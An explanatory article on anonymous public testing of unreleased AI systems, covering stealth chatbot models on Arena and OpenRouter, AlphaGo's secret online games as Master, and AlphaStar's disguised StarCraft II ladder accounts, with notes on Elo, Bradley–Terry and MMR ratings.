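# Anonymous public testing of unreleased AI systems

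## What is an anonymous public test, and why do developers run them?

In late July 2025, Google needed a codename to test an unfinished image editor anonymously on a public comparison site. When a colleague asked product manager Naina Raisinghani for one, she suggested "Nano Banana", combining two of her own nicknames. The model went up in early August. For a few weeks, people praised its editing and guessed who had made it, until Google employees dropped hints on X, as Marini recounts in *How Nano Banana got its name* (2026).

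This was an anonymous public test, in which a developer lets members of the public play against or use an unreleased AI system without saying whose it is, and sometimes without saying that it is an AI. It took place on LMArena, earlier called Chatbot Arena. SlashGear's *Why Google's Nano Banana Pro Image Model Has Such A Weird Name* notes that the site is now called Arena. Under the site's rules, given in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model is unreleased if the public can neither obtain its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) nor reach it through a public service.

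The practice is about ten years old. Around New Year 2017, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ran a new version of its Go program AlphaGo on two Go servers under the names Master and Magister. In 2019 it entered AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft II, on that game's competitive ladder. A model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on Chatbot Arena without explanation in April 2024, and unnamed models have since become routine.

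AlphaStar's trial is a borderline case of an anonymous public test. Blizzard, the game's publisher, announced it beforehand in *DeepMind Research on Ladder* and asked players to opt in, but did not tell them which matches AlphaStar would play.

An open beta also lets the public try unfinished software, but under the maker's name. One coding model had both an anonymous release and a named preview within days. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, wrote in *Grok Code Fast 1* (2025), dated 28 August, that it had quietly released the model the week before under the codename "sonic". GitHub had offered it to programmers under its real name on 26 August, in *Grok Code Fast 1 is rolling out in public preview* (2025). Arena also has a named route, in which the developer publicly promises to make the model generally available within two weeks of its score appearing and confirms in writing that the tested model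 is the one it will release.

A closed test excludes the public and relies on testers under contract. xAI also used something close to this for Grok Code Fast 1, asking experienced developers to routinely rate the model on everyday tasks. A leak exposes a system against its developer's wishes. Leaks can also happen during an anonymous test, when the developer has deliberately made the model public and only its name leaks. In *gpt2-chatbot confirmed as OpenAI* (May 2024), the programmer Simon Willison reported that an error message had tied gpt2-chatbot to OpenAI's platform.

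### Where the tests take place

On a game server, the system plays under an account like any other. It wins or loses games against other players, who can often inspect its record.

The research group LMSYS opened Chatbot Arena in 2023. A visitor types a request, two unidentified models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site then shows the models' names, using a code name for an unreleased model. LMSYS (2024) described this as a preview service for open-source and commercial developers. Under the rules of April 2026, Arena keeps an unreleased model running until it has at least 1,000 votes or the developer withdraws it. Arena then gives the results privately to the developer and takes the model down. Every pairing includes at least one publicly available model. The public sees a score only if the developer later releases the model and the score goes onto the leaderboard.

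OpenRouter is a marketplace where programmers can reach hundreds of models from different companies through a single interface, as Contrary Research describes, and swap one for another without rebuilding their software. It calls a model from an unnamed provider a "stealth model". The entry for Crouton Alpha, dated 3 November 2026 in OpenRouter's *Stealth*, is typical. An outside provider "who has chosen to remain anonymous" runs the model, OpenRouter only passes requests along, and the model is free to use.

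On OpenRouter, people try the model on their own work and talk about it, but they don't vote on it. The most visible public number is traffic, counted in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Traffic is a poor guide to how capable a model is, because a free model can draw heavy use from people who would never choose it at full price.

### Recognition, jump detection and attribution

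Outsiders can learn three things about a disguised system. Recognition is correctly concluding that an unknown player or model is an unreleased AI system. Jump detection is having enough results to conclude that the system is clearly stronger than any public one. Attribution is identifying the developer, either by inference or through the developer's confirmation.

How hard it is to recognise an unreleased AI system depends on where it is tested. Go and StarCraft players must first work out whether their opponent is a machine. Users of a chatbot site already know that, so they only have to work out whether the model is new. Within a day, Willison wrote in *My notes on gpt2-chatbot* (2024) that gpt2-chatbot looked like a stealth preview. OpenRouter labels its stealth models as such, so recognising one there takes little skill.

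When Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 11 March 2026, many users took it for the next model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A week later, the phone and car maker Xiaomi said it was an early build of its own MiMo-V2-Pro, according to a Reuters report carried in The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*. Users had also disagreed about how good it was. NDTV's *Mysterious 'Hunter Alpha' AI Goes Viral* quoted one who thought it no better than Llama 3, an old model from Meta.

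People can identify the developer of an anonymous model without measuring how capable the model is. Quasar Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 3 April 2025, and within days Kilo, a maker of coding tools, noted in *Quasar Alpha* that the identifiers in the model's responses followed OpenAI's format. This suggested that OpenAI had made the model, but a weak OpenAI model would have had the same kind of identifiers. Eleven days after the launch, OpenRouter's *Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha Reveal* (2025) confirmed that the model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

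In April 2026, an anonymous video generator called HappyHorse took first place on a blind-voting leaderboard, ahead of the leading models from ByteDance and Kuaishou. Alibaba said some days later that the model was its own, according to *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园). If HappyHorse's lead was larger than the noise in the votes, people could know that a better model had arrived without knowing who had built it.

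On a game server, an account that beats leading professionals day after day demonstrates its strength even if nobody has realized it is a program. The account Master had defeated more than 50 top players by the time DeepMind confirmed it was AlphaGo, according to the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo confirmed as Master/Magister* (2017).

Users could identify an anonymous model's likely maker without recognizing the model itself, as the case of Ox Alpha, a stealth model of August 2026, shows. Users found that it split text into tokens much as GLM-5.3, a public model from the Chinese company Zhipu, did, and that it returned similar error messages. Those clues suggested that Zhipu had made it, but they would also have fitted GLM-5.3 itself under a false name. People suspected an unreleased variant because Ox Alpha accepted images and video, whereas GLM-5.3 was chiefly a text model. Zhipu had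 not claimed Ox Alpha when GeekPark wrote about it, but the software vendor GitKraken lists it as GLM 5.3 Flash.

Ox Alpha also shows why jump detection tends to lag. In an early community test, it passed about 8 of 10 software tasks, ahead of several well-known models, but it scored about 63% in a later test on a larger sample. With ten tasks, one more success or failure changes the score by ten percentage points.

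### Putting a number on strength

The Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, turns results into a number for playing strength. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one side will win:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's, and the expected score is the average result per game, with a win counting as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. Equally rated players each have an expected score of 50%. A lead of 100 points raises it to 64%, and a lead of 400 raises it to 91%. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so they are 10 to 1 at 400 points and 100 to 1 at 800.

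After a game, the system compares the actual result with the expected one and moves both ratings by a fixed fraction of the gap. A player therefore gains a good deal from beating an equal but almost nothing from beating a much weaker player. A rating of 1,500 is uninformative without the other players' ratings, because only differences matter. Small differences are also hard to detect, since a 20-point lead predicts a score of only 53%, and a short run of games is not enough to distinguish that from luck. StarCraft II pairs players using its own strength score, the matchmaking rating (MMR).

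The Bradley–Terry model gives each chatbot a strength s and sets the chance that A beats B in a vote at s_A / (s_A + s_B). This is the Elo formula if s equals 10^(rating/400). The model fits all the strengths at once by choosing the values that make the full record of votes most probable, whereas Elo's method adjusts two ratings after each game.

Chatbot Arena first rated models with Elo and later switched to Bradley–Terry, as Singh, Nan and colleagues explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). A plain win rate would overrate a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Bradley–Terry corrects for that and attaches a margin of error to each rating. It requires that the comparisons be a fair sample of what the models can do, that chains of pairings connect every model to every other, and that strength be transitive. If A beats B and B beats C, Bradley–Terry rates A above C even if the two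 have never met. But if C also beats A, perhaps because each is best at a different kind of request, no single list of ratings can describe the three properly.

### Why developers withhold the name

Developers test game-playing systems anonymously mainly because people play differently against a famous machine. A StarCraft player who knows that the opponent is AlphaStar may try strange openings to confuse it, and the result is then a poor guide to how it would do in an ordinary match. Blizzard explained that DeepMind wanted games in which players "use their usual mix of strategies". The other conditions fit that purpose: AlphaStar met opponents through normal matchmaking, a win or loss changed a player's matchmaking rating as usual, and AlphaStar did not learn from the games.

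Anonymous testing lets people judge a chatbot without being influenced by its brand. According to GeekPark, OpenRouter co-founder Alex Atallah later said of Quasar Alpha that the platform and the lab wanted to see how people would use and assess the model without knowing who had developed it. This reason fits OpenRouter, where models otherwise carry their makers' names, better than Arena, which hides every model's name until after the vote. On Arena, a codename mainly keeps the reveal from announcing a product early, and Marini justifies the practice on the ground that the models are still being refined. NDTV also suggests that a model that fails under a codename does not harm the company's reputation, though this is the outlet's interpretation, not a developer's statement.

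A developer may also want to know whether a prototype works outside the laboratory. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, said that the Master games served "to check that it's working as well as we hoped". xAI went further with sonic, watching what users wrote and releasing several new versions during the test. This was useful to xAI but made the model harder for others to measure, since results from the start and end of the week could come from different versions with the same name.

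Testing a model under real conditions also tests the connection to it. The researcher Serafim Batzoglou needed 551 requests to get 87 usable results from Ox Alpha on a reasoning benchmark, and he could not tell whether the empty answers and errors came from the model or from OpenRouter's connection to it.

Developers also run these tests to collect usage data. OpenRouter's *“Stealth” model* (2025), the launch notice for Quasar Alpha, warned users that OpenRouter would log all prompts and answers so that it and the lab could understand "how it's being used and where it can improve". Terms vary. Hunter Alpha's provider reserved the right to use what it logged to improve the model, while the notice for Crouton Alpha rules out training. Arena shares conversations from tests of unreleased models with their developers, after running tools to remove personal details. According to GeekPark, traffic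 from the free period also helps a company decide whom to sell to and at what price.

Critics suspect that much of this is publicity. GeekPark argues that, in the right venue, anonymity is a form of marketing, especially for Chinese companies that foreign programmers have heard of but whose models they have never tried. A mysterious free model gets clicks that a press release would not. GitKraken calls the practice free marketing without the baggage of a company's reputation. Google's account gives the suspicion some support, since Raisinghani says the funny name helped discussion grow, and the company kept the name. Praise can also come from interested parties. The Hindustan Times reported that Stripe's chief executive, Patrick Collison, had called Ox Alpha "very impressive". In the same month, according to Contrary Research, Stripe reportedly agreed to buy OpenRouter for more than $7 billion.

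Still, a developer can enjoy the attention and also want an honest test. Singh and colleagues severely criticize how Arena has handled private testing, but accept that there are valid reasons to offer it. OpenRouter's preparations for Quasar Alpha also seem to have been for more than publicity. Its staff spent about 24 hours disguising error messages and identifiers that might reveal OpenAI's involvement, according to an interview in *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* (2025), a post by the coding-tool vendor Roo Code. They expected determined users to see through the disguise anyway, but wanted it to last for a two-week trial.

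## What could Go players tell from Master's sixty games?

By the end of 2016 the public had seen AlphaGo win two matches, 5–0 against the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and 4–1 against Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. Lee's one win left open the possibility that a top professional could still beat the program in some games. Kotaku Australia noted that one public ranking placed AlphaGo second in the world, behind the Chinese teenager Ke Jie. Ke had declared after Lee's defeat that AlphaGo could not beat him, and he had agreed to play it on a date not yet set, according to Quartz. Go players therefore had reason to expect AlphaGo to play again, but they expected it to use its own name.

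Other teams also had strong programs, so an unidentified program could have been one of theirs. Kotaku Australia reported that a Japanese program, evidently Zen, had the support of Japan's Go association and that its makers put it about 500 Elo points behind AlphaGo. A gap that large gives the weaker player an expected score of about 5%. The Chinese company Tencent was building Fine Art, which Ke Jie once beat by mirroring its moves across the board, according to The World of Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017). In the thread *Who's playing in Tygem?* (2017), a member of the forum Life in 19x19 who was relying on machine translation reported that another program, Xing Tian, was about as strong as the AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. One team's estimate of its own program and a second-hand remark are thin evidence, but they suggest that DeepMind's lead looked smaller to outsiders than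 it was.

### Seven days on two servers

News reports differ on the account names, the dates and even the number of games. The best guide is *AlphaGo*, a list of games and their starting times on the website of CWI, the Dutch research institute for mathematics and computer science.

| Date | Server and account | Games | Opponents included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 December | Tygem, as Magist | 1–10 (the last just after midnight) | Xie Erhao, Yu Zhiying, Meng Tailing |
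| 30 December | Tygem, as Master | 11–20 | Park Junghwan, Lian Xiao, Ke Jie (two games each) |
| 31 December | Tygem, as Master | 21–30 | Chen Yaoye and Park Junghwan (two games each), Mi Yuting |
| 1 January | Fox, as Master | 31 | Li Qincheng |
| 2 January | Fox, as Master | 32–41 | Gu Li (two games), Iyama Yuta, Kim Jiseok |
| 3 January | Fox, as Master | 42–50 | Shi Yue, Park Junghwan, Ke Jie |
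| 4 January | Fox, as Master | 51–60 | Nie Weiping, Chen Yaoye, Shin Jinseo, Gu Li |

AlphaGo therefore played as both Master and Magister on Tygem, a Korean server, but only as Master on Fox, a Chinese one. Bambusch (2017), in *Mysterious Tygem user Master(P) turns out to be AlphaGo*, placed Master on Tygem and Magister on Fox, while IBTimes UK's *Surprise! Google's AI neural network has been secretly beating world's top Go* (2017) had them the other way round. AlphaGo played half of the sixty games before the new year. Bambusch gives 41 wins by then, but that was the total on the evening of 2 January.

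CWI's list has 44 different opponents, so the American Go E-Journal was probably counting games when it reported more than 50 beaten players. Some of the names are conjectures because players on these servers use pseudonyms. Even Ke Jie's Tygem account was not officially confirmed as his, according to a forum member in *The Master Files*, although Ke posted his thoughts about the new AI after that account's first two losses.

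The games were very fast. Forum members said players had three 20-second periods on Tygem and 30-second periods on Fox, with no other thinking time. Under this system, called byo-yomi, a player who moves within a period gets the full period again for the next move. A player who runs over loses that period, and loses the game when none are left. Park Junghwan, ranked third in the world, lost his first game to Master by running out of time.

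Between one o'clock and about six on 30 December, Master beat Park, then Lian Xiao twice, then Ke Jie twice, then Park again. After moving to Fox, it beat the Chinese veteran Gu Li twice on the morning of 2 January. Gu then offered 100,000 yuan, about $14,400, to any human who could beat the account, according to Scientific American's *Secret Test of Google AI Bot Stops Top Go Players*. Iyama Yuta, Japan's leading player, lost to Master that evening in front of more than 4,000 online spectators. Ke lost a third game the next night.

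On 4 January the Chinese news site Sina was ready to broadcast the games live. Zhou Junxun of Taiwan tried copying Master's moves symmetrically and lost. Chen Yaoye played next, but his internet connection failed after a few moves. This was technically a draw under the server's rules, according to *Is AlphaGo the Master?* (Dou, 2017), and some spectators joked that Chen had broken the winning streak. Quartz therefore counted 60 wins and a tie, and *Who's next?* (Gong, 2017) counted 61 matches, while CWI leaves out the abandoned game. All three counts are consistent with Master starting 61 games and winning the 60 it finished.

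Chen played again that afternoon from a television studio, with another professional, Meng Tailing, sitting behind him to suggest moves. Chen lost by a point and a half. Nie Weiping, aged 64 and a hero of Chinese Go in the 1980s, lost by seven and a half. Gu Li came back for the sixtieth game and lost by two and a half.

### Machine or human, and whose machine?

The earliest known written statement that Master was a machine came from Ali Jabarin, a European professional. He was at a tournament with Ke Jie on 30 December and had been watching the games when he wrote on Facebook that the account was "definitely some strong computer". A forum member copied the post into *Who's playing in Tygem?*. Jabarin gave the score as 20–0, which dates the post to about a day after Magist's first game and five days before DeepMind's confirmation. He said he did not know whether it was AlphaGo. On 4 January,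 Dou found nearly universal agreement that Master was an AI, but still a heated debate over whether it was AlphaGo.

Master's unbroken run of wins was the best evidence that it was a machine, however many wins it strictly takes to rule out a human. The other clues were weaker than they seemed. Yu Bin, head coach of China's national team, ruled out a human player partly because Master moved about every five seconds. That pace would prove little if the format required at least three moves every 20 seconds, as China Daily's *Secret identity of Go 'master' revealed* (2017) reported, because human players would also have had to average under seven seconds a move. But the newspaper seems to have misunderstood the three 20-second periods. With a fresh 20 seconds for every move, a steady five-second rhythm through difficult positions is much odder.

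People also noticed how much Master played. A forum member worked out that it was playing about ten games a day, from ten in the morning to ten at night in China. Few professionals would keep that up against such opponents, but the hours fit a person working at a desk, and Master did have a human operator. According to a member of *Who's playing in Tygem?*, DeepMind programmer Aja Huang later explained on Facebook that an operator had entered two moves wrongly because the games were so fast. The operator could also explain a misleading clue, a polite message to Jabarin declining a game. Kotaku Australia took this as a sign that the account might not be wholly an AI.

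Master often played very early on the 3-3 point, three lines in from both edges of a corner. Xu Ying, a professional, said that teachers would never allow children to play there so soon. According to The World of Chinese, players at first thought the AI must have lost its mind, and they praised its methods only after it had won every game. They needed the results to tell whether a strange move was a blunder or a discovery. The moves also did little to identify the developer, since nobody outside DeepMind had seen enough of an improved AlphaGo to know its style.

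People suspected Master was AlphaGo because it was far better than the professionals, and AlphaGo was the only program that had beaten one of the very best of them in a public match. The forum member who described Xing Tian also reported that Ke Jie rated Master much higher than Xing Tian. If Xing Tian matched the AlphaGo of March 2016, then Master had to be a large improvement on any program the public had seen. Professionals could detect this jump in strength from the play, but that didn't identify the developer, because a rival could have made a sudden advance.

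People also pointed to weaker clues. On 29 December, Science News promoted an article on Twitter with the words "AlphaGo: Now I am the master", and the account changed its name from Magist to Master the next day. One forum member saw a hint in "gold master", the software industry's term for a finished version ready for copying. When asked about the speculation, Huang replied only "interesting".

It was also reasonable to doubt that Master was AlphaGo. Kotaku Australia pointed out that Google had heavily publicised AlphaGo's earlier matches, so an unannounced appearance would have been unusual. Google also already had two accounts reserved on the leading Chinese and Korean servers, and Master was neither of them. Forum members recalled Huang saying that AlphaGo would play under its own name. The account had registered from Korea, which made a South Korean program a natural guess. Observers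 also suggested Zen, Tencent and the Taiwanese computer maker Acer.

An earlier, inconclusive attempt to identify AlphaGo online should have made players cautious about Master. In February 2016 a Korean news channel suspected that a Tygem account called "deepmind" was AlphaGo. In *AlphaGo seems to be on Tygem... and it seems quite strong*, the forum user CutFirstThinkLater listed the evidence, which was a British account, a sudden improvement after December 2015, and a style that a professional who was also an AI programmer thought typical of a machine. The channel also reported that one opponent had suspected a robot and beaten it with a bizarre opening, but another forum member replied that this opponent played the same opening against everybody. Huang reportedly said that he had played the games himself, which some members doubted because he was not strong enough. The account had won just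 11 of its last 20 games, so people could judge only by its name and style.

### Who already knew?

Before DeepMind identified Master as AlphaGo, the Western China Metropolis Daily reported that it was an updated version of AlphaGo in a beta test. Chinese media also reported that both servers had signed non-disclosure agreements with Google. Quartz called these reports unconfirmed. The Next Web's *Google secretly squared off its AI against leading Go players* (2017) credited the newspaper with starting the rumours, but Jabarin was already considering AlphaGo on the second day. The non-disclosure agreements would have been hard to infer from the games, so the report of them looks more like a leak.

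Ke Jie, by his own account, also had inside knowledge. On 4 January he thanked AlphaGo on the social network Weibo and described himself as "someone who knew its identity from the beginning", according to a forum member's translation in *Who's playing in Tygem?*. He added that he was in hospital and regretted not being able to try a last idea he had been preparing for a week. He did not say in the post how he knew. In later retellings, somebody told him in advance. That is plausible, especially as Google executives had visited the Chinese Go Association in December and met leading players, but his post does not confirm it.

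Ke's knowledge changes the value of some of the evidence. When Jabarin met him on 30 December, Ke was "a bit shocked" and kept repeating that the opponent was too strong. If he already knew that he was playing AlphaGo, he would have been shocked by how much it had improved. His reported comparison with Xing Tian would then be an expert's assessment, made knowing who had developed the system, and couldn't count as an outsider's guess about an unknown machine.

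Everyone else learned Master's identity on the evening of 4 January. Before the last game with Gu Li, Master's operator wrote in Chinese on Fox that he was AlphaGo's Dr Huang. Some forum members were still cautious. One could find no confirmation from DeepMind, and another wondered whether a human was playing with a program's help. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind then confirmed on Twitter that Master and Magister were a new prototype of AlphaGo. He added that the unofficial testing was over and that full-length official games would follow later in the year.

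The players' reactions were as much about their own game as about the machine. After his first losses, Ke wrote that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go" (HPCwire, *Humans Beware There's a New Alpha Dog on the Go Block*, 2017). Gu wrote that AlphaGo had overturned professionals' control and judgement (Morris, *Google's AlphaGo AI Runs the Table on Asia's Go Champs*, 2017). By May, Ke was playing an early 3-3 move against AlphaGo itself, and said he was deliberately imitating it.

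### How much better was it?

Hassabis's statement gave no rating and did not explain what DeepMind had changed. The sixty games could not establish Master's rating either. In the Elo formula, a higher rating always makes a perfect score more likely, so a 60–0 record can set a minimum for the rating gap between Master and its opponents but no maximum.

Players could not judge Master's strength from its winning margins. Of the sixty games, 45 ended in resignation and one on time. In the 14 that the players counted out, Master won by between half a point and seven and a half points, and two professionals lost by only half a point. But AlphaGo chose the moves that gave it the best chance of winning, even when they gave up points, so a player who lost by half a point could have had as little chance of winning as one who resigned early.

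The first public measure of the new version's strength came in May 2017, at a summit in Wuzhen where AlphaGo played Ke Jie. The World of Chinese reported that the new version would be about equal to the 2016 version if it gave the older one three handicap stones, which are extra stones the weaker side places before play begins. Hassabis said that the program had a more powerful architecture and now learned almost entirely by playing against itself. In January, one forum member had wondered whether Master had trained without human games at all. This was a good guess about the direction of the work, but it fits a later program, AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described in October 2017 in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

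A chart from DeepMind (2017) puts the rating of the AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol at about 3,700 and Master's at about 4,800. Taken at face value, that 1,100-point gap means Master would win over 500 games for each one it lost to the earlier version. Nobody watching the servers in January could have worked out the size of that gap.

DeepMind calculated these ratings from games between programs, with five seconds of thinking time per move, so they also don't measure how much better Master was against people. A new version of a program can learn to exploit the old version's particular mistakes, including ones no human would know how to punish. It then beats the old version by far more than its improvement against professionals would suggest. The three-stone comparison has the same weakness because it also pits one version of AlphaGo against another.

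The link between DeepMind's scale and human players was also weak. Lee's 4–1 defeat corresponds to a lead of about 240 points for AlphaGo, but the lead would be only 70 if he had won one more game, and the calculation would give no finite answer if he had won none. Master's games with humans did not strengthen the link, because Master never lost.

Master's fast games also left open how well it would play with more time. The Go programmer Rémi Coulom told Scientific American that fast games favour computers, though he expected Master's results to carry over well to slow ones. In Wuzhen, AlphaGo beat Ke 3–0 in long games, the first lasting more than four hours. That answered the doubt about fast time limits, but because AlphaGo won every game, the match still gave no upper limit to its strength against humans.

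## How did StarCraft players find AlphaStar?

Go players had to discover for themselves that DeepMind was testing something, but StarCraft players got a public notice. On 10 July 2019, Blizzard announced that experimental versions of AlphaStar would soon play a small number of games on StarCraft II's European ladder. Blizzard asked for volunteers but would not reveal when or how often AlphaStar played. Players knew who had made the AI and which server it would use, so they only had to find its accounts.

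DeepMind hoped players wouldn't find AlphaStar, because it wanted them to play as usual. "We wanted this to be like a blind experiment," said David Silver, who co-led the project, in Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*.

In StarCraft II, each player builds a base, gathers resources and raises an army in real time. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. They choose one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and call for different strategies. A game takes about ten minutes. Ranked play has seven leagues, and the highest, Grandmaster, holds the top 200 players in each region.

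### Ten secret wins and an argument about speed

AlphaStar had played professionals before, and those opponents knew they were facing an AI. On 12 December 2018 it beat Dario Wünsch (TLO) by five games to none, and a week later it beat Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa) by the same score. DeepMind kept both matches secret until a live broadcast on 24 January 2019, according to the timeline in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019).

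The wins came with several qualifications. AlphaStar could play only Protoss against Protoss, on one map, and Protoss was not TLO's usual race. It could also see everything visible on the map at once, while a human has to move a camera and sees about one screen at a time. During the broadcast, MaNa played another game against a version that had to use a camera, and won by exploiting its clumsy handling of its units. That version had only half as much training as the ones that had beaten him.

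The longest argument was about speed. StarCraft rewards players who give commands quickly, and speed is usually measured in actions per minute. DeepMind maintained that AlphaStar was no faster than a person, and the raw figures seemed to support this. In their second game, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute and MaNa averaged 270. In their fastest five seconds, AlphaStar reached a rate of 495 and MaNa reached 615.

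Korzekwa found that MaNa's fastest bursts came early in the game, when he was switching between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar's came in battles, where every command counted and none missed. In 15 recorded games between professionals, people usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute in combat, and Korzekwa could not confirm anyone above about 450. AlphaStar reached nearly 500 or more in every game it won against MaNa. Korzekwa concluded that its speed had probably decided the match, though he found the comparison much harder than he had expected because it is often unclear which human clicks matter.

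DeepMind changed AlphaStar's limits for the ladder, with advice from professionals. AlphaStar now had to use a camera in every game and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, including camera movements. It took about 110 milliseconds to respond to an event on screen, but it could be slow to notice a surprise because it decided in advance when to look next, on average 370 milliseconds later. Korzekwa pointed out that the blind trial gave DeepMind a reason to set realistic limits, since players would have recognized an opponent as fast as the January version as an AI.

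### Three versions on the ladder

DeepMind tested AlphaStar at three stages of its training. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Nature*, 30 October 2019) gives the details.

The first version, AlphaStar Supervised, only learned to imitate people. It trained on 971,000 recorded games by players in roughly the top fifth, then on 16,000 games won by very strong players. The other two versions went on to league training, in which many copies of AlphaStar play one another. Some copies train only to find weaknesses in the main copies, which then learn to fix them. AlphaStar Mid had 27 days of league training and AlphaStar Final had 44.

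| Version | Training | Games | Accounts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Imitation only | 30 per race, 90 in all | A new one for each race | Terran 3,947, Protoss 3,607, Zerg 3,544; on average above 84% of players |
| Mid | 27 days of league training | 60 per race, 180 in all | A new one for each race | Top 0.5% of players |
| Final | 44 days of league training | 30 per race, 90 in all | Several, starting near Mid's rating | Protoss 6,275, Terran 6,048, Zerg 5,835; above 99.8% of players |

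Press accounts give either 30 or 90 games for Supervised and either 50 or 180 for Mid. For Supervised, the lower figure counts one race and the higher all three. The 50 for Mid is the number of games after which, according to Vinyals and colleagues, AlphaStar lost its anonymity. Mid went on to play 60 with each race. They did not say whether the 50 games were with one race or all three together. One race is more likely, since 50 games across all three would mean that players picked out accounts that had played only about 17 games each.

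### How players found the accounts

Gong's *Where's AlphaStar?* reported on 28 July, two and a half weeks after the announcement, that Reddit users had singled out three accounts on the European server. All three had "barcode" names, made up of capital I's and small l's that look almost identical on screen. Kotaku Australia explained that top players often keep a barcode account to stop rivals from studying their strategies before a tournament. A barcode name therefore made AlphaStar harder to distinguish from strong human players.

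The account names were a better clue when compared, because somebody had evidently numbered the accounts in order. In *A new Star is born*, a student report from Heidelberg University, Daub (2019) reads each I as a 0 and each l as a 1, which turns the names into 31, 32 and 33 in binary. The first account played only Protoss, the second only Terran and the third only Zerg.

The players' main discovery was that the three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over much the same period, with 60 each when Gong wrote. Three accounts with matching totals, one for each race, look like a single experiment, even though plenty of other accounts must have 60 games.

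The accounts' high win rates could draw attention, but they were weaker evidence that a machine was playing. The accounts had won 53, 53 and 52 of their games, or 88% overall. But a new account starts without a rating and faces many ordinary players on its way up, so a professional starting afresh would also win most of the time.

The evidence that a machine was playing came from replays, which are files listing every command each player gave. Anyone who had met one of the suspected accounts could study how it played. High-level players assign their units to numbered keys, called control groups, so that they can select an army with one press. The suspected accounts never did. One Reddit user explained that AlphaStar sent its commands to the game through a software interface instead of a keyboard and mouse. Gong was unsure whether the absence of control groups was a reliable test, but the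 published paper later supported it. Vinyals and colleagues wrote that AlphaStar could select any set of its units anywhere on the map, whereas people need control groups to do this and have less flexibility.

According to Scientific American, players also saw the accounts perform actions that would be extremely hard, if not impossible, for a person. Daub described one such action, switching to another part of the map for less than a second, just long enough to give an order. The accounts also made mistakes that strong human players almost never make. Korzekwa saw AlphaStar trap itself in its base with its own buildings, crowd its army into a dangerous bottleneck, and stick with a plan that plainly wasn't working. The combination of very precise control and beginners' mistakes was more revealing than either would have been alone.

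The Dutch player Lowko met a suspicious opponent while streaming his games. Near the end, when the opponent had clearly lost, it lifted its buildings off the ground and flew workers into his base to fight. Lowko won, and he saw only when he watched the replay that his opponent had behaved strangely throughout and had never used a control group. Korzekwa found no clear case of anyone recognising AlphaStar during a match. This mattered most for DeepMind's purposes, because players who realised only afterwards had still played in their usual way.

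The three accounts often greeted opponents with "gl hf" ("good luck, have fun"), which was one clue that they might be human. But the actions that Vinyals and colleagues list for AlphaStar do not include chat, so a person or a separate script presumably typed the greeting. Like Master's polite message to Ali Jabarin, it did not show that a human was playing.

Blizzard's announcement probably helped the search more than any of these clues. Thousands of players already knew that an AI was playing among them and whose it was, so they could pool their replays to find it. Otherwise, three barcode accounts with odd habits would have looked like cheats or eccentric professionals, and few people would have thought of comparing them. Yet the announcement did little to spoil individual games. A poster in the Blizzard forum thread *AlphaStar paper is out* argued that people play tens of thousands of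 games a day and AlphaStar had played only a few hundred, so no sensible person would prepare to meet it.

The announcement must also have led some players to think wrongly that they had played AlphaStar. Gong found many people on Reddit claiming to have played it. Its three versions played 360 games in total, so at most 360 people can have been right, and some of those had played the much weaker Supervised version.

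### DeepMind changes its accounts

The discovery damaged DeepMind's measurement of the middle version, Mid, because the team stopped its games while its rating was still rising, so its final level is unknown. A forum poster in *AlphaStar paper is out* gave its last ratings as 6,066 for Protoss, 5,920 for Zerg and 5,621 for Terran. These ratings are unofficial, and the same post is wrong about the number of games the final version played. If they are right, another 17 days of training brought a large gain for Terran, a smaller one for Protoss and none for Zerg.

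For the final version, DeepMind switched accounts regularly and ran several at once. This removed the clue that had exposed the first three accounts, since no single account had to play a full set of games. The new accounts also didn't climb conspicuously from the bottom, because each began with a rating drawn at random from around the level that Mid had reached.

Changing accounts also made AlphaStar harder to rate. Battle.net, Blizzard's matchmaking system, updates an account's matchmaking rating (MMR) after each game, and this no longer worked with the results scattered over several accounts. DeepMind used the probability model behind the system instead:

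chance of winning = Φ((r − r_opp) / 568)

Here r is AlphaStar's rating, r_opp is the opponent's, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the ratings into a probability. DeepMind chose the value of r that made the actual wins and losses most probable. To check the method, the team applied it to TLO's last 200 games and got a rating of 6,334, compared with his average Battle.net rating of 6,336.

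A 400-point lead in MMR predicts a win 76% of the time, while the same lead in Elo predicts a win 91% of the time. Gaps in MMR therefore look more impressive than they are to readers used to chess or Go ratings.

AlphaStar Final won 61 of its 90 games, including 25 of 30 as Protoss and 18 of 30 each as Terran and Zerg. Its Terran rating was 213 points higher than its Zerg rating, despite equal wins, because it faced different opponents. All three ratings were at Grandmaster level, though 30 games per race leave a wide margin of error.

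No known report from before 30 October 2019 tied a particular account to the final version. In a report dated six days earlier, Daub named only the three accounts from July and wrote that AlphaStar had stopped playing on Battle.net. If most players believed this, few would still have been looking. Some of the final version's opponents may still have realised they had played AlphaStar. People were sharing dozens of suspected replays by mid-September, and the missing control groups would have been as visible in the final version's games as in Mid's. But this clue helped only someone who already had a replay and a reason to open it, and an account with few games gave people little to compare.

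### What did a Grandmaster rating mean?

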